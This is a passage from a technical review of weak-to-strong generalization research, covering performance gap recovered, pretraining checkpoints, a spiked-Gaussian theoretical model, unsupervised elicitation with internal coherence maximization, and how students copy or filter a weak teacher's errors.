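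If the network was frozen, we should also expect a strong link between probe and student accuracy. The two would both be linear classifiers using the same model's final activations for the same task, differing mainly in that the probe learns from correct labels and the student from the teacher's. Both also improve early in training, and any two quantities that rise together will correlate. A harder test would be whether small changes in probe accuracy after the initial rise predict small changes in student accuracy. The probe also has limited practical use because it needs correct labels.

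The more serious gap is the missing accuracy of the ceiling models, which Yao and colleagues trained on correct labels. For each checkpoint they report only the student's and teacher's accuracy, so readers cannot calculate PGR or see how it changed during pretraining.

The probe is a rough substitute for the ceiling because it learns from correct labels, and its rise suggests that the ceiling rose too. The student's score can correlate perfectly with the ceiling whether PGR stays constant or grows. Suppose the teacher scores 60% and the student gains half a point for every point the ceiling gains. If student and ceiling pass 60% together, the student scores 64% when the ceiling is 68%, and 68% when the ceiling is 76%, so PGR is 0.50 both times. If the student reaches 60% only when the ceiling is already at 64%, it scores 62% and 66% at those two ceilings, and PGR grows from 0.25 to about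 0.38.

PGR stayed flat in OpenAI's reward modelling experiments, and it could plausibly do the same when only the amount of pretraining varies. Longer pretraining could likewise raise the accuracy of the student and the ceiling together, leaving the share of the gap recovered unchanged.

### A mathematical model of pretraining as a head start

To explain why pretraining should matter, Yao and colleagues analyse a setting simple enough for proofs. Each input x is a list of d random numbers. The inputs vary equally in every direction except one, called v, along which they vary more:

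x ~ N(0, I + λvvᵀ)

This is spiked Gaussian data. The spike v stands for a concept that is prominent in the pretraining text, and λ measures how much it stands out. The correct answer depends on the input only through a direction v*:

y = f(v* · x)

A function of this form is a single-index model. The alignment ρ = |v · v*| measures how relevant the prominent concept is to the task, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The teacher is a fixed direction positively correlated with v*, and the student is a direction w trained to match the teacher's labels. The teacher and student have the same form and number of parameters, so the student can be stronger only because it starts from a better direction. The theory therefore separates the effect of pretraining from that of size, as the experiment does.

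#### Failure from a random start

Yao and colleagues choose a function f with no overall linear or quadratic trend, such as f(z) = z³ − 3z, which makes the task hard for a student that starts far from the correct direction, v*. For this function and inputs without a spike, the correlation between the student's outputs and the correct ones is the cube of the correlation between the student's direction and v*. In 10,000 dimensions, a random direction typically has a correlation of about 0.01 with v*. The outputs then have a correlation of about one in a million, which leaves the student almost nothing to learn from.

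Yao and colleagues adapt an earlier result to show that a student with a random start makes no progress towards v* as d becomes large, even when it trains on correct labels. The student and the ceiling model both end up worse than the teacher.

The result assumes that the number of training examples grows only in proportion to d, so it does not cover students with far more data. It also assumes that the teacher is already correlated with v*. A teacher that had to learn from a random start under the same conditions would also fail, so the result compares an informed teacher with an uninformed student.

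#### Pretraining as principal component analysis

In the model, principal component analysis (PCA) stands in for pretraining. It gives the student a starting direction v, along which the unlabelled data vary most. PCA does not determine the sign of v, so the student starts from whichever of v and −v fits the weak labels better.

The amount of pretraining corresponds to α, the number of unlabelled examples per dimension. When λ = 1, the correlation between the direction that PCA finds and the true spike approaches √((α − 1)/(α + 1)), which is 0 at one example per dimension, 0.71 at three, 0.89 at nine and 0.99 at 99. Multiplying by ρ gives the student's starting correlation with v*. Pretraining therefore has no benefit below a threshold, helps a lot just above it, and adds little once the student's correlation is close to ρ. More data of the same kind cannot raise the starting correlation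 above ρ.

The relevance of the pretraining data matters as well as its quantity. *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise* (2021) found that pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, generally made image classifiers more robust to wrong labels. However, it did not improve accuracy on PatchCamelyon, a dataset of microscope images of tissue.

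#### The region around the truth

Yao and colleagues then prove that there is a region around v* in which training on weak labels pulls the student towards the truth. If r is the student's distance from v*, the strength of the pull, measured as the gradient's component along the line to v* multiplied by r, is at least

μr² − φr

μ describes how sharply the loss curves upward near the truth, and φ is the largest distortion that the teacher's errors can cause in the gradient. The expression is positive when r is greater than φ/μ. At smaller distances from the truth, the teacher's errors may cancel the pull toward it.

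The proof starts from the loss on correct labels, which curves upward in every direction at v*. Because the derivatives of f are bounded, this curvature changes gradually and stays at least half as strong throughout a region around v*. Switching to the teacher's labels changes the gradient by at most φ. As d grows, the region does not shrink, but a random starting direction gets closer to perpendicular to v*.

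In three worked examples, the proof guarantees a region that extends 0.6° to 6.1° from v*, depending on the example. Yao and colleagues argue from a simulation that the real region is much wider, about 50°. But the simulation used an alignment of 0.65, which corresponds to an angle of 49.5°, so the students stopped near 50° because of that choice. With the two stronger spikes tested, the pull towards the truth (μ) was still greater than the distortion from the teacher's errors (φ) at that angle, which suggests that the region reaches at least that far. With the weakest spike, the distortion was larger.

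#### The error bound

If the student starts inside the region, and the teacher's bias and the training steps are small enough, the student very probably stays inside. After T steps, its expected squared distance from v* is at most

q(2 − 2τ) + (1 − q)(7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²), where q = (1 − δμ/d)^T

plus a term that vanishes as d grows. In this bound τ is the correlation with v* at the edge of the region, δ sets the step size, and G limits the noise in the gradient. The weight q falls from 1 towards 0 during training, so the bound moves from the squared distance at the edge of the region to an error floor. For example, with τ = 0.7, a floor of 0.1 and q = 0.37, it is 0.37 × 0.6 + 0.63 × 0.1, or about 0.29.

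Smaller steps reduce the first part of the floor, 7δG/μ, but not 2φ²/μ², which comes from the teacher's bias. Yao and colleagues therefore argue that student accuracy stops improving because, once pretraining has placed the student in the region, the teacher's errors limit how close it can get to the truth.

The bound does not show how much of the student's advantage comes from the weak labels. In one simulation, the teacher had a correlation of 0.5 with the truth, and students started with correlations of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The student at 0.1 never outperformed the teacher. Those at 0.7 and 0.9 ended up better than the teacher, but pretraining had already made them better before they were trained on its labels. Their initial distances from v* were 0.77 and 0.45, compared with 1.00 for the teacher. Bao and colleagues' 14B student was similarly better than its teacher at the start. With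 prolonged training, the simulated students' error moved back towards the teacher's level.

Another simulation is better evidence for weak supervision itself. A student with an alignment of 0.4 started further from the truth than its teacher but ended closer, provided that the learning rate was neither too low nor too high. In this model, weak labels can make a student better than its teacher, but only from a reasonable starting point.

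### Threshold or continued growth

The levelling off in the checkpoint experiment might mean that a student needs a certain amount of knowledge and gains nothing from more. It might also mean that more knowledge keeps helping, but too slowly or on too few tasks for this experiment to detect.

Part of the apparent threshold comes from the definition of success. Because a student either beats its teacher or doesn't, even steady improvement produces a checkpoint at which failure turns into success. In the simulations with a detectable spike, error fell smoothly as alignment increased, including where it crossed the teacher's level. Testing the same checkpoints with several teachers would help distinguish gradual improvement from a real transition in the student. If the improvement is gradual, better teachers should move the crossing to later checkpoints, whereas a real transition would stay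 at the same checkpoint.

The plateau is also hard to interpret because models learn less from each additional token as training goes on. Between steps 4,000 and 143,000, the amount of text Pythia has trained on doubles about five times, and more than three of those doublings come before step 39,000, about a quarter of the way through. A student that improved by the same amount with each doubling would make 64% of its gain by then, and its curve would appear to level off. Random error could hide the remaining gain, since an accuracy near 65% measured on 4,000 test examples has a standard error of about 0.75 points.

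Other studies suggest that models keep gaining useful knowledge well beyond this point. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained models of fixed size on different amounts of text. They completed a separate training run for each amount, because developers lower the learning rate towards the end of training and a checkpoint taken before then can perform worse. They then further pretrained the models on mathematics and fine-tuned them on correct solutions. When scored on the most common of 16 answers, their 1B model solved about 8% of mathematics problems after 20 billion tokens of initial pretraining, 15% after 80 billion and 17% after 320 billion. The benefit of general pretraining levelled off at around 80 to 160 tokens per parameter.

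Pythia-6.9B finished training at 43 tokens per parameter, well below that range. The two studies used different data, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the Pythia students stopped improving while the model was still acquiring knowledge useful for other tasks. A linear head and 4,000 noisy preference labels may not be enough to reveal that knowledge. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only preference tasks and propose testing mathematics and programming next.

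The effect of extra pretraining also depends on the task. *Amuro and Char* (2024) fine-tuned checkpoints on correct labels. On tasks that the model had already learned in pretraining, earlier checkpoints gained more from fine-tuning than later ones. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another and which the model had not learned in pretraining, later checkpoints did better after fine-tuning, even when they had done no better before it. Pretraining can therefore add knowledge that improves performance only after fine-tuning.

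#### Fluctuations and losses late in training

Yao and colleagues attribute the late fluctuations to errors in the weak labels, consistent with the error floor in their theorem. However, the theorem describes successive steps of one fine-tuning run, while the fluctuations occur between separate runs on different checkpoints. Probe accuracy also fluctuated, even though the probes were trained on correct labels, so errors in the weak labels are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

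Pretraining itself may be unstable in a way that ordinary tests miss. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic examples whose answers ran 1, 2, 3, followed by a problem whose answer broke the sequence. OLMo3-32B answered 81% of these problems correctly after 2.17 trillion tokens, none after 2.19 trillion, and 82% after 2.21 trillion. Its performance on common datasets stayed stable throughout. Wen and colleagues found similar swings in how checkpoints generalized after fine-tuning. These swings may be linked to the fluctuations Yao and colleagues found, but the study did not use weak teachers and so does not show this. Still, comparing two single checkpoints could be misleading, and averaging the results of several neighbouring ones would be safer.

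Long pretraining can also make a model harder to adapt. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) found this in checkpoints of three open models fine-tuned on data that included Anthropic's preference comparisons. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) found that longer pretraining can make the outcome of fine-tuning more sensitive to small disturbances. An experiment with frozen networks would not show either problem, because both arise when fine-tuning changes the network's own parameters. Students whose parameters are all fine-tuned, like those of Burns and colleagues, might lose some of the benefit of additional pretraining.

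### Extra pretraining, weak supervision and size

Researchers can also add pretraining to a finished model. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained Llama-3.2-3B on a further 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and compared it with the original. They fine-tuned both versions on either full reasoning or final solutions alone, then applied reinforcement learning with poor feedback. In one condition, 70% of the training problems had the model's own most common wrong answer as their reference answer. Another condition provided only eight problems, and a third rewarded the model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers.

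With mostly wrong reference answers, the original model made no meaningful progress after either kind of fine-tuning. The version with extra pretraining improved, and it did best in all three conditions when it had also been fine-tuned on full reasoning. When it had been fine-tuned only on final solutions, it made modest gains with wrong reference answers and failed in the other two conditions. No weaker model supplied the feedback, so this is not weak-to-strong generalization in the strict sense. But the experiment supports one part of the knowledge explanation, that extra relevant pretraining can help a model of fixed size learn from unreliable feedback. It also shows that the knowledge may be of little use until other training makes it accessible.

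Qi and colleagues found evidence that size and pretraining may not have separate effects. They compared 1B and 4B models that were pretrained on the same amount of general text, then given the same further pretraining on mathematics and the same fine-tuning on correct solutions.

| General pretraining | 1B model, accuracy on mathematics | 4B model, accuracy on mathematics |
|---|---:|---:|
| 80 billion tokens | 12.1% | 11.3% |
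| 160 billion tokens | 12.8% | 22.0% |

With 80 billion tokens of pretraining text, the 4B model did no better than the 1B model. Doubling the text added less than one point to the 1B model's score and almost 11 to the 4B model's. Because the models trained on correct solutions, their scores correspond to ceilings rather than to the scores of students trained by a weak teacher. If weakly supervised students behave similarly, the growth in OpenAI's experiments may have required more parameters and more text together, and there would be no single answer to how much each contributed on its own.

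Answering this question for weak-to-strong generalization would require students that vary in both size and amount of pretraining. Yao and colleagues used only one student size in each family, but the Pythia models would allow the full comparison. Every Pythia size has the same checkpoint schedule, batch size and order of training data, so researchers could take students of several sizes from the same pretraining steps, train them with the same teacher, and measure a ceiling for each. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) uses a similar design to study reinforcement learning. It compares 1B and 4B models pretrained on the same 50 billion tokens, along with another 1B model pretrained on 10 billion more. No published study appears to have varied both size and pretraining in this way with weak teachers.

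## Experiments that change what the student already knows

Yao and colleagues found that early checkpoints make poor students, but an early checkpoint is worse than the finished model at nearly everything, so it is hard to tell from this result how much any one kind of knowledge matters. In more selective experiments, researchers have given a finished model a task's text before weak supervision, chosen students whose pretraining data did not include the answers, and measured how accurate a student can be without a teacher.

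A measurement without a teacher splits PGR into two terms:

PGR = (baseline − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher) + (student − baseline) / (ceiling − teacher)

A student's performance gap recovered (PGR) is the sum of two parts. The first is the student's head start over the teacher, based on its baseline accuracy without the teacher's labels. The second is what training on the weak labels added. For Bao and colleagues' 14B student, the PGR of about 0.80 consists of a head start of 0.68 and a contribution of 0.12 from training. If a student comes close to its ceiling with no teacher, the weak labels explain little of its performance, however high its PGR.

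The split is only as accurate as the baseline. If a badly worded prompt fails to bring out knowledge the model already has, the baseline is too low and the second term overstates how much the model gained from the labels.

### Prompting the student without training it

Prompting is the baseline that takes the least compute, because it needs no training. Burns and colleagues wrote a short instruction for each of seven language tasks. The instruction for SciQ was to respond with 1 if the proposed answer to a science question was correct and 0 otherwise. A zero-shot prompt contains only the instruction and the question, while a five-shot prompt adds five labelled examples.

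With correct labels in the examples, both kinds of prompting worked poorly at most model sizes and improved sharply at the largest, where five-shot prompting was competitive with fine-tuning on correct labels on many of the tasks. Five examples are far too few to teach a model science or ethics, so the largest models must already have known much of what these tasks require. The largest students also had the highest PGR in OpenAI's main language experiments. Much of the increase in PGR with student size could therefore come from what the students already knew, although Burns and colleagues averaged the prompting results over the seven tasks and did not convert them to PGR.

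Putting the teacher's labels into the five examples in the prompt lowered accuracy compared with correct labels. Smaller students did worse this way than after fine-tuning on weak labels, but the largest did about as well or better. Prompting leaves a model's parameters unchanged, so larger students' better use of weak labels cannot come only from fitting the teacher's errors slowly during fine-tuning. Other possible explanations are that larger students have more latent knowledge of the task, or that they are better at working out a task from examples in a prompt.

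The pretraining data for the chess models included games by players with an Elo rating of at least 1800, a strong club standard. These players did not always choose the best move, but their games gave the models a good deal of relevant knowledge, and zero-shot accuracy on chess puzzles rose with model size. After training with much weaker teachers, some students solved fewer puzzles than the same model did zero-shot.

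PGR can be positive despite this kind of damage. Suppose a teacher solves 20% of puzzles, the untrained student model 45%, the trained student 35% and the ceiling model 60%. PGR is 15/40, or about 0.38, which counts as weak-to-strong generalization. The student's head start over the teacher contributes 0.63, and training on the weak labels subtracts 0.25. Losses like this would help explain why PGR fell as chess students grew, since the larger models had more skill to lose.

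Copying the teacher's errors may not fully explain why students stagnate on hard puzzles. In a separate experiment, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on correct answers to easy puzzles only. The models beat their zero-shot accuracy on the full test set, but did about the same or slightly worse on puzzles rated above 2000. A weak teacher is presumably right mostly on easy puzzles, so its students could stagnate on hard ones even if they ignored its mistakes.

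### Reading a task's text before weak supervision

In reward modelling, students of every size recovered only about 10% of the gap. Pretraining may not have made the idea of a preferred reply salient enough for weak labels to elicit. Burns and colleagues tested this by adding a step before weak supervision, in which they trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and candidate replies in the reward modelling data, exactly as in pretraining. This training included all the replies, even those that raters had ranked worst, but none of the ratings.

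This step also improved the ceiling model, which is trained on correct labels, so the researchers gave it the same extra training. PGR still rose by about 10 to 20 percentage points against this higher ceiling. When they also used correct labels to stop training at the student's most accurate point, PGR reached about 30–40%, comparable to the language and chess results.

The comparison changes only the text the student was trained on, keeping its size and the teacher's labels fixed. Relative to the gap, the student's accuracy rose by more than its ceiling did. This is also evidence for the harder half of the knowledge explanation, that a model's knowledge can become easier to elicit.

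It is less clear what the student gained from the reading. Burns and colleagues describe the effect as greater salience, meaning that the student already had the concept and the text made it more prominent. But some replies came from people or stronger models, so the text may have taught the student what a good reply looks like. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this possible leak and suggest repeating the experiment with replies from weaker models only.

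### Linear probes on the student's activations

Linear probes are another way to study what the student knows, because they can find information in a model's activations that its answers do not reflect. On a subset of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train linear probes on the strong model's final activations. The probes averaged 72% accuracy, compared with 82% for fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels. A linear classifier therefore could not recover the best available solution from the base model's final activations.

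The researchers then fine-tuned the model on weak labels before training the probe on correct labels. The probe's accuracy rose from 72% to 78%, closing 60% of the gap to full fine-tuning, which reached 82%. The probe was also noticeably more accurate than the student's own answers after weak supervision. Training on flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to extract, but the student's final classification step did not fully use them.

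Elicitation could explain this result if fine-tuning moved existing knowledge from earlier layers to the last one, but the student could also have learned something new from the weak labels. The five conditions that Burns and colleagues compared do not include a model fine-tuned on the same text without labels, which would show whether the labels mattered or training on the text alone was enough. Because the probe needs correct labels, its 78% accuracy measures what the student's activations contain, not what weak supervision achieved.

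Burns and colleagues also ran the weak-to-strong experiment with both networks frozen, training only a linear classifier on top of each. Accuracy was lower than with full fine-tuning, but the trends were qualitatively similar. Any gain a frozen student makes over its teacher must come from features the student already had. Size could still explain the gain, because larger language models usually have more final-layer activations as well as better ones.

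### Pretraining leakage and a test with vision models

In all of these language experiments, pretraining may have already shown the student the answers. Burns and colleagues think their pretraining data very likely contained simple science questions like those in SciQ, at least in some form. Weak labels may then only need to point the student towards a kind of answer that was common in that data, which could make elicitation easier than it would be for superhuman knowledge. Burns and colleagues conjecture that such leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning, since prompts work best when they resemble the pretraining text. If so, the prompting results above overstate how easy it would be to elicit a model's knowledge on a task without leakage.

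To remove leakage, Burns and colleagues turned to image classification on ImageNet, which requires sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. The teacher was AlexNet, a 2012 network with an accuracy of 56.6%. The students were ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/8, a more accurate vision transformer. Both had been pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without category labels or captions. The researchers froze both students, trained a linear classifier on top of each using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 images, and tested the classifiers on another 10,000.

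| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/8 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trained on correct labels (ceiling) | 63.7% | 74.9% |
| Trained on AlexNet's labels | 60.7% | 64.2% |
| Gain over AlexNet, in points | 4.1 | 7.6 |
| Gap between AlexNet and ceiling, in points | 7.1 | 18.3 |
| PGR | 0.58 | 0.42 |

Both students beat AlexNet by a clear margin, so weak-to-strong generalization does not require pretraining data that contain the answers. The weak labels were still necessary in this experiment. Pretraining gave the students features that separate kinds of object, but a DINO network has no names for the categories and cannot be prompted for them. Without AlexNet's labels, it could only guess and would be right about 0.1% of the time.

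The stronger student was more accurate but recovered a smaller share of the gap. Its ceiling was 11.2 points higher than ResNet-50's, but its accuracy was only 3.5 points higher. The trend on OpenAI's language tasks was the opposite, which might mean that trend depends on leakage.

Two models are too few to support that conclusion. They differ in architecture as well as strength, and Burns and colleagues trained the ResNet-50 classifier for 20 passes through the data and the ViT-B/8 classifier for five. ResNet-50's PGR is also more sensitive to error because its gap is narrow. An error of one point in the student's accuracy would change the PGR by 0.14 for ResNet-50, compared with 0.05 for ViT-B/8.

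To match ResNet-50's PGR, ViT-B/8 would have needed about 67.2% accuracy, three points more than it reached. The difference in training may account for some of that shortfall. A real trend would have to appear across several sizes of one architecture, all with the same pretraining and training on weak labels.

### Elicitation without a teacher

Prompting can badly underestimate what a language model can do alone. A fairer baseline trains the model the same way as a weak-to-strong student, but on labels it produces itself. Researchers call this unsupervised elicitation.

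The best-known method is internal coherence maximization (ICM), which Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed at Anthropic and elsewhere. ICM searches for a set of labels that the pretrained model can easily predict from one another. It gives each candidate set the score

U = α × Σ log P(label | example, all other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

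The sum is high when the labels follow a single concept that the model recognises, such as mathematical correctness. Two different answers to the same problem cannot both be right, so the penalty discourages trivial solutions such as marking every answer correct. The weight α balances the sum against the penalty.

The search starts with about eight randomly labelled examples. At each step, ICM picks an example, assigns the label with the highest probability under the model, given all the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally keeps one that lowers it, which helps the search escape poor solutions. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels. According to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical paper, such methods work because the pretrained model acts as a prior. The most coherent set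 of labels is the one with the shortest description under that prior, so the result depends directly on which labels pretraining made simple to describe.

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on judging solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K), judging answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies (Alpaca). They compared ICM with fine-tuning on labels from GPT-4o, a commercial chat model.

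| Task and model | Zero-shot | GPT-4o's labels | Model's own labels | Human or benchmark labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA, Llama 3.1 70B | 60% | 81.9% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Alpaca, Llama 3.1 70B | 50% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

A teacher's apparent value depends heavily on the baseline. On GSM8K, GPT-4o's labels appear to add 27 points over zero-shot prompting, but the student scores 1.9 points lower with them than with its own labels.

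Unlike GPT-4o, the teachers in another of the tasks were weak. When Wen and colleagues asked people to guess which of two blog posts a man had written, people were right only 60% of the time. Llama reached about 80% accuracy with its own labels, the same as with correct labels. It did worse with a prompt containing 48 human-labelled examples, which is unsurprising because only 53.8% of those labels were correct.

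#### Simpler methods and the meaning of the ceiling

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing ICM. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) ran the published code on Alpaca, where label accuracy rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46%. They also found that the consistency rule for TruthfulQA leaks information about the correct labels, and that a trailing space in the original prompts may have lowered the zero-shot scores.

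Their own results nevertheless support the main finding, because much simpler methods performed almost as well as correct labels on small training sets. On Alpaca, a prompt with one randomly labelled example scored within a point of prompts with correct labels. A random label carries no information about the right answer, so the example can only have shown the model the form of the task. On Alpaca and GSM8K, fine-tuning the model on its own zero-shot answers, after removing contradictions, also came close to matching correct labels. A high PGR from a weak teacher on such tasks would therefore have shown very little.

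The results changed when Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000. Correct labels improved accuracy by roughly another 10 points, while the unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing and some collapsed to near chance. The researchers suggest that the model learned something new in the larger runs. If so, the ceiling no longer measured only what the base model knew. OpenAI trained each of its chess ceiling models on 50,000 correct answers. If larger models learned more from those answers, PGR would fall with size even if weak labels elicited the same share of what each model already knew.

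#### Dependence on model size

Wen and colleagues expected ICM to improve with the capability of the pretrained model, and its absolute scores did. Reward models trained on 5,000 self-labelled comparisons scored 0.69 on average with Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.79 with the more capable Claude 4 Sonnet. The gap between ICM and supervised training, which is a better analogue of PGR, shows no single trend.

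Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) made the widest comparison in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, testing two sizes from each of three model families. They used ICM to infer how a group, such as the people of one country, would answer survey questions, and put the inferred answers into a prompt as examples.

| Test | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (Wen and colleagues) | Llama 8B falls moderately short of correct labels | Llama 70B is about level with them |
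| Reward models, 5,000 comparisons (Wen and colleagues) | Claude 3.5 Haiku slightly beats human labels | Claude 4 Sonnet falls short of them |
| National opinions (Mahbub and colleagues) | Five models of 7B to 32B get half to two-thirds of the gain from correct labels | Llama 70B gets all of it |
| Preferred style of reply (Mahbub and colleagues) | The smaller model in each family gains more over zero-shot | The larger model gains less |

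More capable models seem to need a teacher less on tasks that are hard for small models. OLMo-3-7B was so weak that it did worse with self-labelled examples than zero-shot on three of the four datasets. On easy tasks, larger models have less to gain because they already do well. The Claude result has a different cause. On the hardest tests, only Sonnet with 5,000 human labels did much better than chance, so it had learned something from the human labels that it could not supply itself.

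These comparisons vary more than size. The larger Qwen model that Mahbub and colleagues used has 30 billion parameters but activates only about 3 billion for each token, fewer than the 14B model it is compared with. None of the studies trained students of several sizes on both their own labels and a weaker model's labels, so it is unknown how much of the growth in OpenAI's language results would remain if the baseline were unsupervised elicitation.

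#### Concepts the student would not choose by itself

Weak labels could still be essential when the intended concept is not the one that stands out to the model. Wen and colleagues built an extreme case by defining the better of two poems as the one containing the word "sun". ICM did no better than chance with Llama 70B, since nothing in pretraining connects that word with quality. The model can easily detect the word, but it had no indication that the word mattered. Even a teacher with mediocre accuracy could have provided that indication.

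More realistic cases cause similar failures. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) added a character to GSM8K prompts who agreed with a randomly chosen solution, which lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points. On a set of political claims, almost every method produced labels that matched a claim's political leaning better than its truth, even when the prompt asked about truth. Canavan and colleagues argue that the usual test datasets make unsupervised methods look too good, because truth is the most salient feature in them. The same datasets would make a weak teacher look unnecessary. The study did not include weak-to-strong training, so it did not test whether a weak teacher would have corrected these failures.

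A few outside labels can also make up for gaps in pretraining. ICM predicted Nigerian survey answers poorly, and Mahbub and colleagues attribute such failures to sparse pretraining data. When they supplied four correct labels for the questions the model was least certain about, accuracy rose by more than 30 points to 70%. Four labels for randomly chosen questions gave only 42%.

A weak teacher may likewise know things that its student does not. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* measures how often teacher and student agree beyond what their accuracies would predict:

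κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models answer 90% and 70% of two-choice questions correctly and their errors are independent, they will agree on 66% of the questions. If they actually agree on 83%, κ is (0.83 − 0.66)/(1 − 0.66), or 0.5. Across the study's 12 model pairs, students gained more from weak labels on tasks where κ was lower. The paper attributes this to complementary knowledge, with the teacher's labels supplying facts that the student lacks. But a student with much latent knowledge that its teacher lacks would also disagree with the teacher often and have more to gain from elicitation. Training each student on its own labels as well would help separate the two explanations, because those labels can't contain anything that only the teacher knows.

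## Experiments that change the teacher's errors

Burns and colleagues found that larger students reproduce fewer of their teachers' mistakes on language tasks, chess puzzles and reward modelling. According to the copying explanation, this is why larger students recover more of the performance gap. But PGR rose with student size only on the language tasks, so copying fewer mistakes does not by itself raise PGR. Experiments with artificial labels support the narrower conclusion that a given student's gain depends heavily on how easily it can learn the teacher's errors.

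### Agreement between teacher and student

Burns and colleagues measured copying by agreement, the share of test examples on which student and teacher give the same answer. If a student repeated all of its teacher's correct answers and none of its mistakes, agreement would equal the teacher's accuracy. Higher agreement therefore means the student has copied errors. If the teacher is right on 70% of examples and the student agrees with it on 85%, the student must repeat at least half of the teacher's mistakes.

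After ordinary fine-tuning, student-teacher agreement was often noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy in all three settings and at every model size, but larger students agreed with the teacher less. On the language tasks, this trend was strongest on examples the teacher got wrong, and it persisted when the researchers compared probabilities instead of counting matching answers.

Burns and colleagues found this surprising, because a larger student has more capacity to fit the labels and is trained to do so. They suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited fine-tuning data. Earlier research on distillation, which trains a student on a teacher's outputs, also found that students have difficulty matching their teachers' predictions even when they have enough capacity.

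On tasks with two answers, the trend only weakly supports the copying explanation, because a student that simply knew more would also agree less with the teacher's errors.

Chess allows many moves, so a student can reject the teacher's wrong move and choose another wrong one. The student's agreement with the teacher can therefore fall without any gain in accuracy.

### Overfitting to weak labels

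Overfitting usually means that a model memorises its training examples over repeated passes. With weak labels, a student can also learn the teacher's general pattern of mistakes from examples it sees only once, then make similar mistakes on new examples. This would explain why, in reward modelling, students much larger than their teachers lost accuracy before the end of the first pass, while students closer in size to their teachers typically improved throughout.

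Stopping each run when accuracy on the true labels peaked, rather than training to the end, raised PGR by about 15 points on language tasks and about 5 in reward modelling. Choosing the stopping point with held-out weak labels gave only about a third of the 15-point gain. When the gap between teacher and student was large, stopping at the peak on the true labels gave a PGR about 15 points higher than stopping based on the weak labels.

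Overfitting thus did the most harm in the pairs where students copied the smallest share of their teachers' errors. The two results are compatible. Suppose a small student repeats 85% of its teacher's errors throughout training, while a large one repeats 50% at its best point and 65% at the end. The large student still copies fewer errors, but training too long harms it more.

Simple ways of discouraging students from copying their teachers did not help. Burns and colleagues tried stronger weight decay and dropout, two standard forms of regularization, and found no significant improvement. Adding random noise to the weak labels made students worse at reproducing them, especially early in training, but did not make the students more accurate in the end. They note that regularization might matter more for students that fit weak labels well.

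#### The number of weak labels

EleutherAI compares weak-to-strong training to Bayesian inference, in which a learner combines new data with a prior, its initial view of which explanations are likely. The weak labels are better evidence for the teacher's imperfect rules than for the truth, but the pretrained student's prior favours the truth.

Suppose the true answers match 70% of the weak labels and an imitation of the teacher matches 95%. An ideal Bayesian learner that started with odds of a million to one in favour of the truth would switch to the imitation after about 34 labels on average. Real students train on thousands of labels and often still beat their teachers, so a preference for the truth is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The teacher's rules must also be hard for the student to find or represent.

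With enough data, even a much larger model can end up no better than its teacher. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), students learned to predict text from a teacher's next-token probabilities, using between 8 billion and 512 billion tokens. Students larger than their teacher outperformed it only when data were limited. With more tokens, their loss rose again and eventually matched the teacher's. According to the paper, this happens because a larger student can represent whatever function the teacher computes and can learn that function from enough of the teacher's outputs. These students had no earlier pretraining, so a pretrained student might need more data before its loss rises to the teacher's.

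In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) reach a similar theoretical result for linear regression in which teacher and student have the same capacity and both train until they fit their labels exactly. The student beats the teacher only for certain intermediate numbers of weak labels, because too few provide too little signal and too many make it inherit the teacher's noise.

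The student then gets more random features than the teacher. When there are fewer labels than features, the number of labels determines how much of the teacher's error the student filters out, and adding labels eventually eliminates the student's advantage over the teacher. When there are fewer features than labels, the student needs a minimum number of features to improve on the teacher, and adding labels helps. In this toy model, the effect of student size depends on the number of labels, so a size trend measured with one number of labels may not hold with another.

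### Artificial errors at the same accuracy

Accuracy measures how many errors a teacher makes, but not how easily a student can learn them. To separate these two properties, Burns and colleagues constructed weak labels that were equally accurate but contained different kinds of errors.

Their simplest experiment used linear probes on SciQ. The student probe used all the features in one mid-sized language model's activations, and each teacher probe used only the first k. The student could therefore reproduce any teacher exactly by ignoring the extra features. The teachers trained on 10,000 examples with correct labels, then labelled another 13,000 for the student.

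| Errors in the weak labels | Can the student reproduce them? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Made by a probe on some of the student's features | Yes, exactly | Little gain, and agreement well above the teacher's accuracy |
| Random, at the same accuracy | No | Student much more accurate than its labels |
| Made by a probe on 300 features, with random errors added | Only the probe's errors | Student about as accurate as the 300-feature probe |

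Random errors did little damage because they cancel out. If 30% of labels are wrong at random, the majority label in a group of 25 similar questions is right about 98% of the time. When the labels contained both random errors and the probe's systematic errors, the student removed only the random ones.

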